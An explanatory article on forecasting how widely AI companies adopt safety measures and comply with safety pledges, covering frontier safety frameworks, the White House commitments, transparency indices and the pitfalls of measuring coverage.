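# Forecasting the adoption of AI safety measures and compliance with AI safety rules

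## What adoption, compliance and plateaus are

Forecasting the adoption of AI safety measures means estimating how many companies or people will take up a precaution, how quickly, and at what level the number will stop rising. It also covers compliance with safety rules, since a law or a public promise changes who has to act and what counts as having acted. The subject is new for AI, but sociologists have counted the adopters of new seeds, medicines and household habits since the 1940s, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

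A recent case illustrates most of the terms in this section. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies pledged to publish a frontier safety framework, and four more joined them later. Such a framework is a developer's published policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks and responding to the results. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models and first proposed such policies. The March 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with published frameworks, and the December 2025 edition listed the same twelve.

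### The terms

Adoption means taking up a safety measure, whether or not any rule requires it. Coverage is the share of the relevant companies, people or activity that has adopted, so coverage among the twenty signatories was 60 percent on both dates. That figure leaves out developers that never signed, and a forecaster who cares more about the risk than about kept promises would want them in the denominator. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had published no framework. It treats IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, as partial cases. Counting both as adopters raises coverage to 70 percent. The companies that still have not adopted after most others have are called holdouts.

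Compliance means doing what a binding rule or a public pledge requires. For the twenty signatories, publishing a framework was both adoption and a step towards complying with their pledge, while for a developer that made no pledge it would be adoption alone. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires a large frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. A company could publish its framework without complying with it, and outsiders would see only the publication.

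Depth of adoption is how fully an adopter carries out a measure. It can change while coverage stays the same. METR checks each framework for nine elements, including capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards), protection of the model against theft, and conditions for halting development. Out of a possible 108 elements across twelve frameworks, METR found 84 in March and 89 in December. For example, the number of frameworks with accountability arrangements rose from ten to twelve, and the number with conditions for halting development rose from seven to eight. The number with a timetable for evaluations stayed at nine, but METR listed xAI's draft framework among them in March and no longer listed xAI in December, when it listed Meta instead. If that change reflects xAI's text and not a stricter reading by METR, it is a small instance of abandonment,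 which is dropping or weakening a measure after adopting it.

The figure of 89 out of 108 reflects only whether a topic appears in the text. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the quality of twelve developers' frameworks, and the scores were much lower. A company that adopted every leading practice already used by its peers would score 54 percent, about three times the median, which implies a median near 18 percent. The assessment also found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. This vagueness leaves room for symbolic adoption, which means announcing or documenting a measure without changing what is done.

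The nine months between METR's two counts were a plateau, a period in which coverage stops rising, whether or not it rises again later. Calling twelve the ceiling is a stronger claim, because the ceiling is the level at which coverage would settle if conditions stayed as they are. Forecasters can't observe the ceiling directly, so they have to infer it from the holdouts' reasons for staying out. A new law or a serious accident would change those reasons and move the ceiling.

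The sufficiency threshold is the coverage that a forecaster predicts would reduce a risk to a stated level. It depends on how the harm happens, so a forecaster can't find it just by counting adopters. If one stolen copy of a dangerous model could cause the harm, nearly every developer able to build such a model would have to adopt the safety measure. When the harm is spread across many systems and users, each new adopter reduces it a little, and 60 percent coverage might reduce it substantially.

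### Who adopts, and what they adopt

Frontier developers are few enough to list by name. Firms that deploy AI, such as a bank or hospital that builds on another company's model, are far more numerous, so a forecaster usually has to estimate from surveys how widely they have adopted a measure. Members of the public also adopt measures, such as checking whether a photograph carries an AI label. The table lists typical measures, with an example of how each can be in place but have little effect.

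| Measure | What it involves | Who takes it up | Shallow version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety framework | A published policy for testing models and acting on the results | Frontier developers | The policy names risks but no result that would trigger action |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Trials of whether a model could help with, say, a biological weapon or a cyberattack | Mainly frontier developers | Testers make little effort to draw out what the model can do |
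| Outside audit | An independent party checks a company's claims | Developers and deploying firms | The auditor sees only what the company selects |
| Incident report | An account of a failure or misuse, sent to a regulator or a shared database | Developers, deploying firms, the public | Companies report trivial cases and keep back serious ones |
| Marking of AI-generated content | A visible label or hidden signal in text, images or sound | Developers and platforms; the public, by checking | Ordinary editing strips the mark |

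Weak testing is a current concern. In both March and December, METR found that only seven of the twelve frameworks included a stated intention to draw out a model's full capabilities.

These groups do not decide independently. A reader cannot check a mark that no developer has inserted, and a hospital cannot ask for the results of tests that nobody ran. The sociologist Everett Rogers used the term "contingent innovation-decisions" for choices that become possible only after someone else has chosen. Coverage among developers can therefore cap coverage among the groups that depend on them.

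### The S-shaped curve

The share of adopters over time often follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly at first, because few people will try something their peers have not tried. It rises faster as later adopters copy earlier ones, then levels off.

The classic example is hybrid corn. The seed reached Iowa farmers in 1928 and, as Rogers (1983) recounts in *Diffusion of Innovations*, yielded about 20 percent more per acre than the varieties it replaced. It also withstood drought better, but farmers had to buy it every year, where they had previously saved seed from their own best plants. Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross, two rural sociologists at Iowa State, asked 259 farmers in two communities to recall when and how they had adopted it, and published the results in 1943. Ten percent had adopted it by 1933, 40 percent by 1936, and all but two of the 259 by 1941. Accounts of the study differ on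 the number of farmers, and Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change* reports that Ryan sent Gross to interview 300.

Those figures give the hazard rate, which is the chance that a non-adopter adopts in the next period. Roughly 2 in every 100 remaining farmers adopted each year up to 1933, about 13 in 100 between 1933 and 1936, and more than half on average from then until 1941. The curve flattened despite this much higher hazard rate because Iowa was running out of farmers who had not yet adopted. The framework count, by contrast, flattened while eight signatories had still to adopt in March 2025, and none of them had done so by December.

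That is weak evidence of a permanent stop, though. If each of the eight had an independent one-in-ten chance of publishing during those nine months, there would still be about a 43 percent chance that none of them published.

In the middle of the corn curve, adoption spread mostly through talk between farmers. Farmers typically first heard of the seed from a salesman, but more often credited neighbours with persuading them. Rogers thought nobody could have stopped the spread once enough good harvests had accumulated, around 1935, though that is easier to see in hindsight. Even so, the average farmer took about nine years from first hearing of the seed to deciding to adopt it. He usually planted a small trial plot first, then waited another three or four years before sowing all his corn land with it. A curve of full conversion (depth) would therefore trail the curve of first plantings (coverage)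 by several years.

Rogers was himself a product of this tradition. He published the first edition of *Diffusion of Innovations* in 1962, after noticing that researchers in agriculture, education and other fields had found much the same pattern without taking much notice of one another. He described diffusion as the process by which a new idea passes through certain channels, over time, among the members of a social system. In the fifth edition, Rogers (2003) put the take-off at about 10 to 20 percent adoption, when networks of personal contact become active. He also listed five qualities that speed an idea up or slow it down, all of them as the potential adopter perceives them:

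- relative advantage over what the person does now;
- compatibility with existing values and habits;
- complexity, which slows adoption;
- trialability, or whether people can try it on a small scale first;
- observability, or whether others can see the results.

Hybrid corn did well on most of these, since a farmer could test it on one acre and his neighbours could see how it grew. A safety measure does worse on the last, because its main result is an accident that does not happen, which a rival company cannot see.

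Corn is therefore a risky default for a forecaster. *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities* describes its acceptance as extremely rapid and complete compared with that of many other scientifically approved practices. Rogers opened his book with a failure in Los Molinas, a Peruvian village of two hundred families, where a health worker spent two years urging households to boil their drinking water and persuaded eleven. Fifteen housewives were already boiling it, which brought the total to about 13 percent. That was within the range where Rogers expected adoption to take off, but it didn't. A forecaster who knew only the percentage would have missed the reasons. By local custom, boiled water was for the sick, and the women who took up the practice included a villager known as sickly and an outsider from the highlands, neither of whom the others would copy.

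Rogers also admitted to a mistake that anyone counting adopters can repeat. In 1954 he interviewed an Iowa farmer who described at length his peculiar ways of using a weed spray, and Rogers recorded him simply as an "adopter". Until the 1970s, researchers did not study how much users alter a measure as they adopt it.

### Three questions for a forecaster

An adoption forecast has to estimate how fast coverage will rise, where it will level off, and whether that level will be enough. Each estimate needs different evidence. Early growth gives some guide to speed, but the ceiling depends on those who have not yet adopted, and whether that ceiling is high enough depends on how the harm arises. The three are easy to confuse on an S-curve, because a steeply rising line seems to be heading for 100 percent.

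The British Navy's adoption of citrus to prevent scurvy shows how a forecast can be right about adoption and its effect but wrong about speed. Rogers reports that in 1601 Captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the crew of one of his four ships. That crew stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 sailors on the other three ships had died by the halfway point of the voyage. The naval physician James Lind confirmed the value of citrus in 1747. Someone who then predicted that the whole navy would adopt it within ten years, and that this would end scurvy aboard, would have been badly wrong, but only about the timing. The navy did not adopt citrus until 1795, and British merchant ships did not until 1865.

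METR's first comparison of the frameworks, in August 2024, covered three policies. Someone who predicted then that most of the signatories would publish within a year, and the rest by the end of 2025, would have judged the speed of adoption well but overestimated its ceiling. Someone who predicted that exactly twelve would publish would have had the count right, but could still have mistaken it for proof of adequate safeguards.

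Car seat belts show how the third question differs from the other two. According to Rogers, an American law of 1966 required belts in all new cars, so a forecast of rapid and complete installation would have been correct. But drivers could still choose whether to fasten them. In 1974 the government tried to get people to wear belts by requiring a device that kept a new car from starting until everyone in the front seats had buckled up. The public disliked the device so much that Congress reversed the requirement after a year, and wearing a belt was optional again until many states passed laws requiring it in the late 1980s.

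## How adoption is defined and measured

A forecaster of seat belt adoption first has to decide whether to count belts installed or belts fastened. For AI safety measures, the forecaster also has to decide which companies to count in the denominator, whether to score adoption as yes or no or on a scale, what evidence to accept, and how to treat a company that publishes nothing. Some of these choices can shift reported coverage by ten percentage points or more, even when no company changes its behavior.

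Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies that signed eight voluntary commitments under the Biden administration. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, marking AI-generated images and sound, and protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), because anyone who copies them has the model. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

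### What counts as adopting

The companies had made promises such as "protecting children" and "advancing privacy", but the White House never stated what would fulfil them. Wang and colleagues therefore broke the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, using the pledge's wording, and wrote a test for each.

Four indicators measured whether companies kept the promise to share information about risks. All sixteen companies passed the one for joining a forum, because all belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a government agency had set up. Nine companies (56 percent) passed for sharing non-public information with other companies, and seven (44 percent) passed for belonging to a forum that passes on information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic (13 percent) passed for sharing information with the government. The proportion of companies that "share safety information"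 therefore ranges from 13 to 100 percent, depending on the indicator.

The scorers also made many small judgement calls. Adobe said it had red-teamed its image generator, meaning it attacked the system to find weaknesses, but it got no point because it did not make clear which risks it looked for. Microsoft hosted a series with the comedian Trevor Noah about what AI could do for global problems, but got no point for public education because the series was a one-off. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the scorers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. These decisions are defensible, but another pair of scorers could have decided any of them differently.

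The automated part of the search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed. A high score therefore shows that a company complied, but not that the pledge changed what it did. To forecast what the next pledge will achieve, a forecaster also needs to know what companies were doing before the last one.

### Who belongs in the denominator

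A measure that covers only signatories leaves out every company that never signed, as with the Seoul pledge. Neither xAI nor Mistral signed the White House commitments, so nothing either company did could lower the signatories' average. Letting companies classify themselves can also leave some out. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that one company declined to take part in its survey of AI developers because it did not see itself as an AI developer. Sometimes no list of covered companies exists, and nobody knows, for example, how many employers New York City's law on auditing hiring software covers.

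A company can also belong in the denominator for one measure and not for another. Palantir signed the promise to protect model weights although, as far as Wang and colleagues knew, it does not develop frontier models. In their abstract, they score Palantir zero on this promise, which makes the average for weight security 17 percent. In their detailed results, they give it full credit by default, which makes the average 23 percent. Leaving Palantir out would make it 18 percent. Palantir's own total is 37 percent with the zero and 47 percent with full credit, and both totals appear in the paper. Default credit had a larger effect on the promise to mark AI-generated images and sound. Eight of the sixteen companies made no models that produce either, and they automatically received full credit. The average was 92 percent for all sixteen and about 84 percent for the eight that did make such models.

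Leaving out items that don't apply to a provider is cleaner than awarding points for them. *Silent Updates* (2026), a scorecard of what AI providers disclose about their models after release, gives each provider's score as a percentage of the points that apply to it. Nine providers averaged 44 percent. Companies that only host other people's models get a separate four-item test.

Adoption can be counted by model instead of by company. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models from 13 providers and reported a mean of 64 percent. In such a mean, a provider with six models counts six times as much as a provider with one.

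Size is the other reason that coverage figures diverge. The table shows ten invented companies, six of which have adopted some safety measure.

| Company | Adopted? | Users (millions) | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 400 | 20% |
| B | Yes | 250 | 8% |
| C | No | 150 | 35% |
| D | Yes | 80 | 5% |
| E | No | 50 | 20% |
| F | Yes | 30 | 2% |
| G | Yes | 20 | 2% |
| H | Yes | 10 | 1% |
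| I | No | 9 | 6% |
| J | No | 1 | 1% |
| Coverage | 60% of companies | 79% of users | 38% of computing power |

If company C adopts next, coverage rises to 70 percent of companies, 94 percent of users and 73 percent of computing power. If J adopts instead, coverage also rises to 70 percent of companies, but the other two figures barely change. A forecast that 70 percent of companies will adopt by next year would come true in either case.

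The best denominator depends on how the harm arises. For labels on AI-generated images, the number of users is a reasonable guide to how many people the measure reaches, though someone who uses several companies' products may be counted more than once. For protection against theft, computing power is probably a better measure, because the companies with the most of it tend to train the most capable models. Anyone can count companies, but developers seldom publish their user numbers or computing power. A forecaster who weights by computing power therefore has to rely on an estimate, which adds error to the forecast.

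### Yes or no, or a scale

A yes/no score doesn't capture how detailed a disclosure is. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed that it had trained a model on 768 chips of one kind and 2,048 of another. For a later model, it gave only "about 1,500 processors" and a rough split between manufacturers. Wan and colleagues point out that the later disclosure was less precise but received the same score.

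Scales can record such differences if every step is defined. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) rates three leading developers from 1 to 5 on how much they reveal about whether outsiders could catch a model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning. The rubric defines only 1 and 5, and the authors acknowledge that scores in the middle reflect their own judgement. Two of them assigned the scores and then consulted outside researchers, so there is no independent second set of ratings for comparison.

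Wang and colleagues scored each indicator yes or no because narrow questions leave less room for opinion, and because many yes/no items add up to something like a scale anyway. The average depends on how the items are weighted. Seven of the 30 indicators concern public reporting and only two concern rewards for outsiders who report flaws, so reporting counts three and a half times as much in the 53 percent average. Weighting the eight commitments equally lowers the average to 49 percent.

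Even narrow questions left plenty to argue about. Two scorers worked through all 480 combinations of company and indicator separately, and agreed on 363 of them, or 76 percent. The whole team then discussed the rest until they settled on a score. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two people who answered at random, each giving a yes 53 percent of the time, would agree on about half of the items. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for this, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

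(0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

That is moderate agreement by the usual convention. Scorers for the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index agreed on 89 percent of 1,300 scores, which gives a kappa of about 0.78 by the same rough calculation. The index also uses yes/no items, but it had been through two earlier editions, and its scorers check whether a company has disclosed a particular fact. Wang and colleagues blamed much of their own disagreement on the wording of the commitments.

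### What evidence to accept, and how to score silence

In the White House study, Wang and colleagues counted a practice only if the company itself had published evidence of it by 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly so that each company could control its own score. They did not accept a company's claim that it had kept a promise without evidence. Salesforce, for example, claimed credit for a programme that pays outsiders to report security flaws, but got no point because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

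Published evidence can indicate that a safety measure exists without showing how well it works. Anthropic earned the point for detecting insider threats because its safety policy indicated that it had a programme for this, but nobody outside the company could check the programme's effectiveness. A company that adopted such a programme only symbolically would easily earn the same point.

The more serious objection is that a company can score 0 on a practice it follows but doesn't disclose. A 0 could mean that the company's documents fell short or that the searchers found none, and neither shows that the company lacks the practice. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. For example, a company that protected its model weights very well but kept its methods secret for good security reasons could have scored 0.

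Wang and colleagues accept that this can happen but still score silence as zero, for several reasons. The companies made their promises publicly and have spoken in favour of transparency, so the public can fairly ask for evidence. Companies could also probably reveal more than they do without harming their security or their business. They note that at least one company had met each of the indicators on weight security, so some disclosure must be possible.

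These are good reasons to want disclosure, but they don't turn the scores into estimates of what companies do. This limitation doesn't matter for public reporting, since a company that publishes no report has not reported, but it matters a great deal for weight security, where companies may have measures they don't disclose. The study found one company, Anthropic, that indicated it had an insider-threat programme. Without Palantir, confirmed coverage is one in fifteen companies, or 7 percent, but true coverage could be anywhere from 7 to 100 percent.

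Later evidence suggests that developers who disclose no measures often have some. Wan and colleagues found that 8 of the 13 developers they scored in 2025 disclosed measures against theft of their weights, and they attributed the better result partly to disclosures that their own project had prompted. The two figures come from different companies and different questions, so they don't measure growth. But they do show that asking developers directly can change some scores from zero to one.

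Searchers also miss things that companies have published. For six companies that sent in no report in 2025, the index team searched by hand and also ran an AI agent over the same kinds of sources. For each company, the agent found relevant information that the people had missed on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators, and the people found information that the agent had missed on 8. All 13 companies then saw their draft scores and could reply, and scores rose by almost ten points on average before publication.

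Silence also affects comparisons between groups. In the White House study, the first seven signatories averaged 69.0 percent and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6 percent. The first group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but Wang and colleagues doubt that this explains the gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months. They suggest that the early signatories' business practices fit the commitments better. Six of the seven also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has published guidance partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments, and those six averaged 74 percent. Inflection, the seventh, signed just as early and scored 37 percent. One company is weak evidence, but its score suggests that signing early did little by itself. Some of the gap may also come from large companies publishing more about the same practices.

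### When the yardstick changes

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few measures of AI companies that researchers have repeated over several years. It scores developers of foundation models on 100 yes/no indicators of what they make public, from training data to safety tests. Foundation models are general-purpose models on which others can build products. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025, which suggests a short-lived improvement. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports the latest result but notes that the criteria had changed.

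The initial rise was partly due to a change in how the information was collected. In 2023 the researchers looked for public information themselves. In 2024 they kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to write their own reports, and companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. That is a real gain in disclosure, but it is much weaker evidence that companies had changed how they build or test models, because many were describing things they already did.

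The fall is harder to interpret because the researchers rewrote the index for 2025. Of the 100 indicators, 9 stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Some requirements became stricter. A company could once earn a point for loosely describing what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Five of the 14 companies from 2024 also dropped out, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined.

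Nine companies have scores in both years. The table combines figures from Wan and colleagues with those from the index's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which reports only that AI21 Labs' score fell by less than ten points.

| Company | 2025 score | Change from 2024 | Who prepared the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Company |
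| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Index team |

Roughly two-thirds of the 17-point drop in the published average from 2024 to 2025 came from changing the list of companies. The nine companies scored in both years averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a drop of five or six points. Seven of them fell and two rose. The departure of five companies with above-average scores accounts for about three more points of the drop, and the arrival of four newcomers, which averaged 21.5, accounts for eight or nine.

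Even the five or six points are doubtful, because not all the reports were written by the companies in both years. All nine companies wrote their own in 2024, but in 2025 the index team wrote them for Anthropic and Mistral, and the team's reports scored about half as much on average as the companies' reports. Part of that difference is probably real, since companies that decline to report may also be more secretive. Wan and colleagues checked this on six items that anyone can see, such as whether the developer has released the model's weights. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 on these and the others averaged 3.5, a much narrower gap than in total scores. Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years, the average fell by less than two points, and parts of the test were harder in 2025.

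That small average combines large movements in both directions, and some companies clearly became less open. OpenAI named the provider of its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the amounts of data, computing power and energy it used for training. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its main model at the time. Mistral's case is different because the index scores each developer's leading model, and Mistral's had changed from one with public weights to one without. The researchers selected these examples, so they don't show how companies changed on average.

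Participation, which doesn't depend on the indicators, also fell. According to Stanford CRFM, 14 of the 19 companies that the team contacted in 2024 submitted a report (74 percent), compared with 7 of 23 in 2025 (30 percent). The rate fell partly because the team contacted more companies, but the number of reports also halved. All seven companies that reported in 2025 had taken part before.

The evidence therefore supports the narrower claims that several large developers stopped publishing particular facts and that fewer companies cooperated with the index. It can't establish how much average transparency changed between 2024 and 2025, or whether the average fell at all among companies that reported in the same way both times. Scoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators would have helped, though the older reports would lack answers to questions added in 2025.

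### A checklist for a measure that two people would score alike

The example running through this list is a test, before release, of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

1. Name an act that outsiders can observe, and set a minimum. "Publishes the result of a biological-weapons test for the model by the day of its release" will do. "Takes biological risk seriously" will not.
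2. List the companies by name, with a rule for adding and removing them, and state which of each company's models counts.
3. Say whether coverage means a share of companies, users or computing power. If the harm depends on size, report a weighted figure next to the plain count.
4. Use yes or no, or else describe every step of the scale in words. For the example, 0 could mean no published result, 1 a result without the method, and 2 a result with enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.
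5. List the sources that count and set a closing date. Save copies, because companies take documents down.
6. Record "no", "declined to say", "found nothing" and "does not apply" separately. Take the last group out of the denominator, and give coverage as a range if many companies fall into the middle two.
7. Keep the wording the same from one round to the next. If it has to change, score one round both ways, and always report the companies that appear in both rounds separately.
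8. Have two people score a sample without consulting each other, and work out their agreement after allowing for chance. Rewrite any item on which they often differ before scoring the rest.

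## What AI companies have adopted voluntarily

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own, and Anthropic (2026) says its example encouraged them. The timing fits that account, but METR had introduced the idea earlier in 2023, so all three companies may have been responding to METR's proposal.

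### From one framework to twelve

The Seoul pledge of May 2024 added a deadline. Signatories promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The later signatories appeared on the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, days before the summit opened.

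| Date | Frameworks published | Companies added |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1 | Anthropic |
| August 2024 | At least 3 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| End of 2024 | Probably 5 | Magic, Naver |
| Early 2025 | 11 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft) |
| End of March 2025 | 12 | Nvidia |
| December 2025 | 12 | None |
| March 2026 | 12 | None |

The figure for the end of 2024 is an inference. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the number of companies with frameworks at twelve or more in November 2025 and said it had more than doubled that year. If the total was twelve, at most five companies had a framework at the start of 2025, and METR lists Magic and Naver directly after the first three. Nvidia missed the deadline. A March 2025 copy of METR's running list still had Nvidia among the companies yet to publish, but METR's comparison from the same month included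 its framework.

Fifteen of the eventual twenty signatories had no framework at the start of 2025, and seven of them (47 percent) published one within three months. None of the remaining eight is known to have published one in the following year. A linear extrapolation from the counts for December 2024 and March 2025 would have predicted that all twenty would have frameworks by July. The statement that the number "more than doubled in 2025" was true in November, but it could easily have suggested that growth was continuing, when all of the known growth had happened by the end of March.

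A deadline probably explains most of this pattern. Companies that already planned to publish had a reason to do it in those weeks, which would have left fewer to publish during the rest of 2025. The deadline may also have led a few companies to publish that otherwise never would have, and the count alone isn't enough to separate the two effects.

The holdouts on METR's list are 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). IBM and Samsung remain partial cases. Three of the six holdouts (01.AI, Minimax and Z.ai) are Chinese, and none of the twelve companies that have published is Chinese.

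The last full count of companies with a framework dates from early 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, for the research organisation GovAI, updated March 2026) counts eleven besides Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides partial evidence from June, when Z.ai and Mistral still had no framework. A forecaster starting in October 2026 should use twelve as the baseline, while allowing for the chance that one of the smaller signatories has published a framework without attracting notice.

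### Coverage by type of risk

The twelve published frameworks differ in the dangers they cover, according to a December 2025 review by METR. Eleven covered biological or chemical weapons in some form. Only six covered the use of AI to automate AI research, which could speed up development faster than companies can test the results. So while 60 percent of the twenty signatories had published a framework, 55 percent had one that covered biological or chemical weapons, and 30 percent had one that covered automated AI research.

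The frameworks also changed while the count stayed the same. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all issued new versions between April and September 2025, according to the version dates in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). In METR's comparison, OpenAI's entry included persuasion, nuclear weapons and radiological weapons in March, but none of these by December. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation.

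Anthropic's policy is good evidence that a voluntary framework can lead to real safety work, at least when the safeguards are affordable. The policy required stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, once a model might help someone with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic activated them in May 2025 and reports that it developed classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers) to meet the standard. This is the company's own account, but it describes a specific product change, and some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers.

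### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine developers in its July 2026 index. It used 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute collected public documents up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside reviewers then gave each company letter grades in the domains they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

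| Company | Signed the Seoul pledge | Published a framework | Grade for frameworks | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D− | D | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | D− | D− (0.87) |
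| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Five of the nine companies had published a framework, and all five were among the seven that had signed the pledge. The grades for those frameworks range from B− to D. xAI received the D, one step above Z.ai and Alibaba, which had no framework but received a D−, partly because reviewers gave them some credit for having safety teams. Reviewers called the thresholds in xAI's framework "effectively non-binding" because it names nobody with the authority to act on them.

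Reviewers found gaps in the better frameworks too. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews dangerous capabilities. It is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without senior executives' approval. Few companies state a threshold as a number. The institute lists most of the policies and safeguards in Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as in operation, and those in OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and xAI's as in progress. Nobody outside the companies has verified this, and the institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

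Between the winter and summer editions, four companies' overall grades fell, one rose and three stayed the same. These changes don't reliably show that the companies' precautions changed. The institute requires a score of 2.3 for a C+, and OpenAI, which had a C+ in the winter edition, missed it by 0.02 points. The text of the results still gives OpenAI a C+, but the table of grades gives a C, which matches the score. The summer edition also had one new reviewer and two new indicators, on serious incidents and on military use, either of which could lower a grade without any change in the company's precautions. xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh is more substantial, but xAI didn't return the survey, for the first time since the first edition, so the reviewers had less to credit.

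The institute takes a side on AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long argued for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. In the press release for the index, its chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". One of the 37 indicators records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, so a company that opposes the prohibition loses credit.

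This stance probably affects the level of the grades more than their order. Existential safety is the domain most exposed to it, and no company scored above a D+ there. Averaging only the other five domains leaves Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the same order at the top and Mistral still at the bottom. A forecaster can therefore use the ranking with some confidence, but a C is not a measured probability that a company's precautions will fail.

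Mistral objected that the method penalises open models. It told Axios that businesses using its models decide how to adapt them and can build in the controls they need. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. The objection has some force for indicators such as whether a developer stops customers from training the safeguards out of a model, because a developer can't prevent this after releasing the weights. But it does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised, since Meta published one while releasing the weights of its main models.

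### Measures other than frameworks

The same nine companies are useful for comparing measures because each measure's adoption is counted out of nine. The table shows how widely they have adopted several measures that the Future of Life Institute tracked.

| Measure | Companies out of nine | Which companies |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the whole EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 4 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Mistral |
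| Reporting to the G7's Hiroshima process, a voluntary questionnaire on safety practices | 3 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Publishing a detailed description of how models should behave | 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Publishing system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user writes anything | 2 | Anthropic, xAI |
| Publishing a whistleblowing policy | 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
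| Running controlled trials of how far the current flagship model helps people cause harm | 0 | None |

Some of these figures depend on how one counts. The total for the EU code would rise to five if it included xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter. Signing is voluntary, but goodwill is not the only reason to do it, because it gives developers a convenient way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Excluding the three of the nine companies based outside the G7 raises coverage for Hiroshima reporting from a third to a half. Meta and Google DeepMind also have some whistleblowing arrangements but have not published a full policy.

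The two companies that publish system prompts are Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its website and mobile apps and logs the changes, but it leaves out the descriptions of the tools a model can use. The published prompts don't apply to customers who connect to the model through their own software. xAI began publishing its prompts in 2025 in response to unauthorised changes that had led its chatbot first to censor political content and then to make racially charged statements. By June 2026, its public collection was about six months out of date.

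The institute found no controlled trials for any of the flagship models it assessed in 2026, but METR describes trials that Anthropic ran on an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see how much the model helped novices with tasks relevant to biological weapons. One explanation, from Anthropic, is that laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If a measure has to be repeated for every model, coverage can fall because releases speed up, even if no company decides to abandon the measure.

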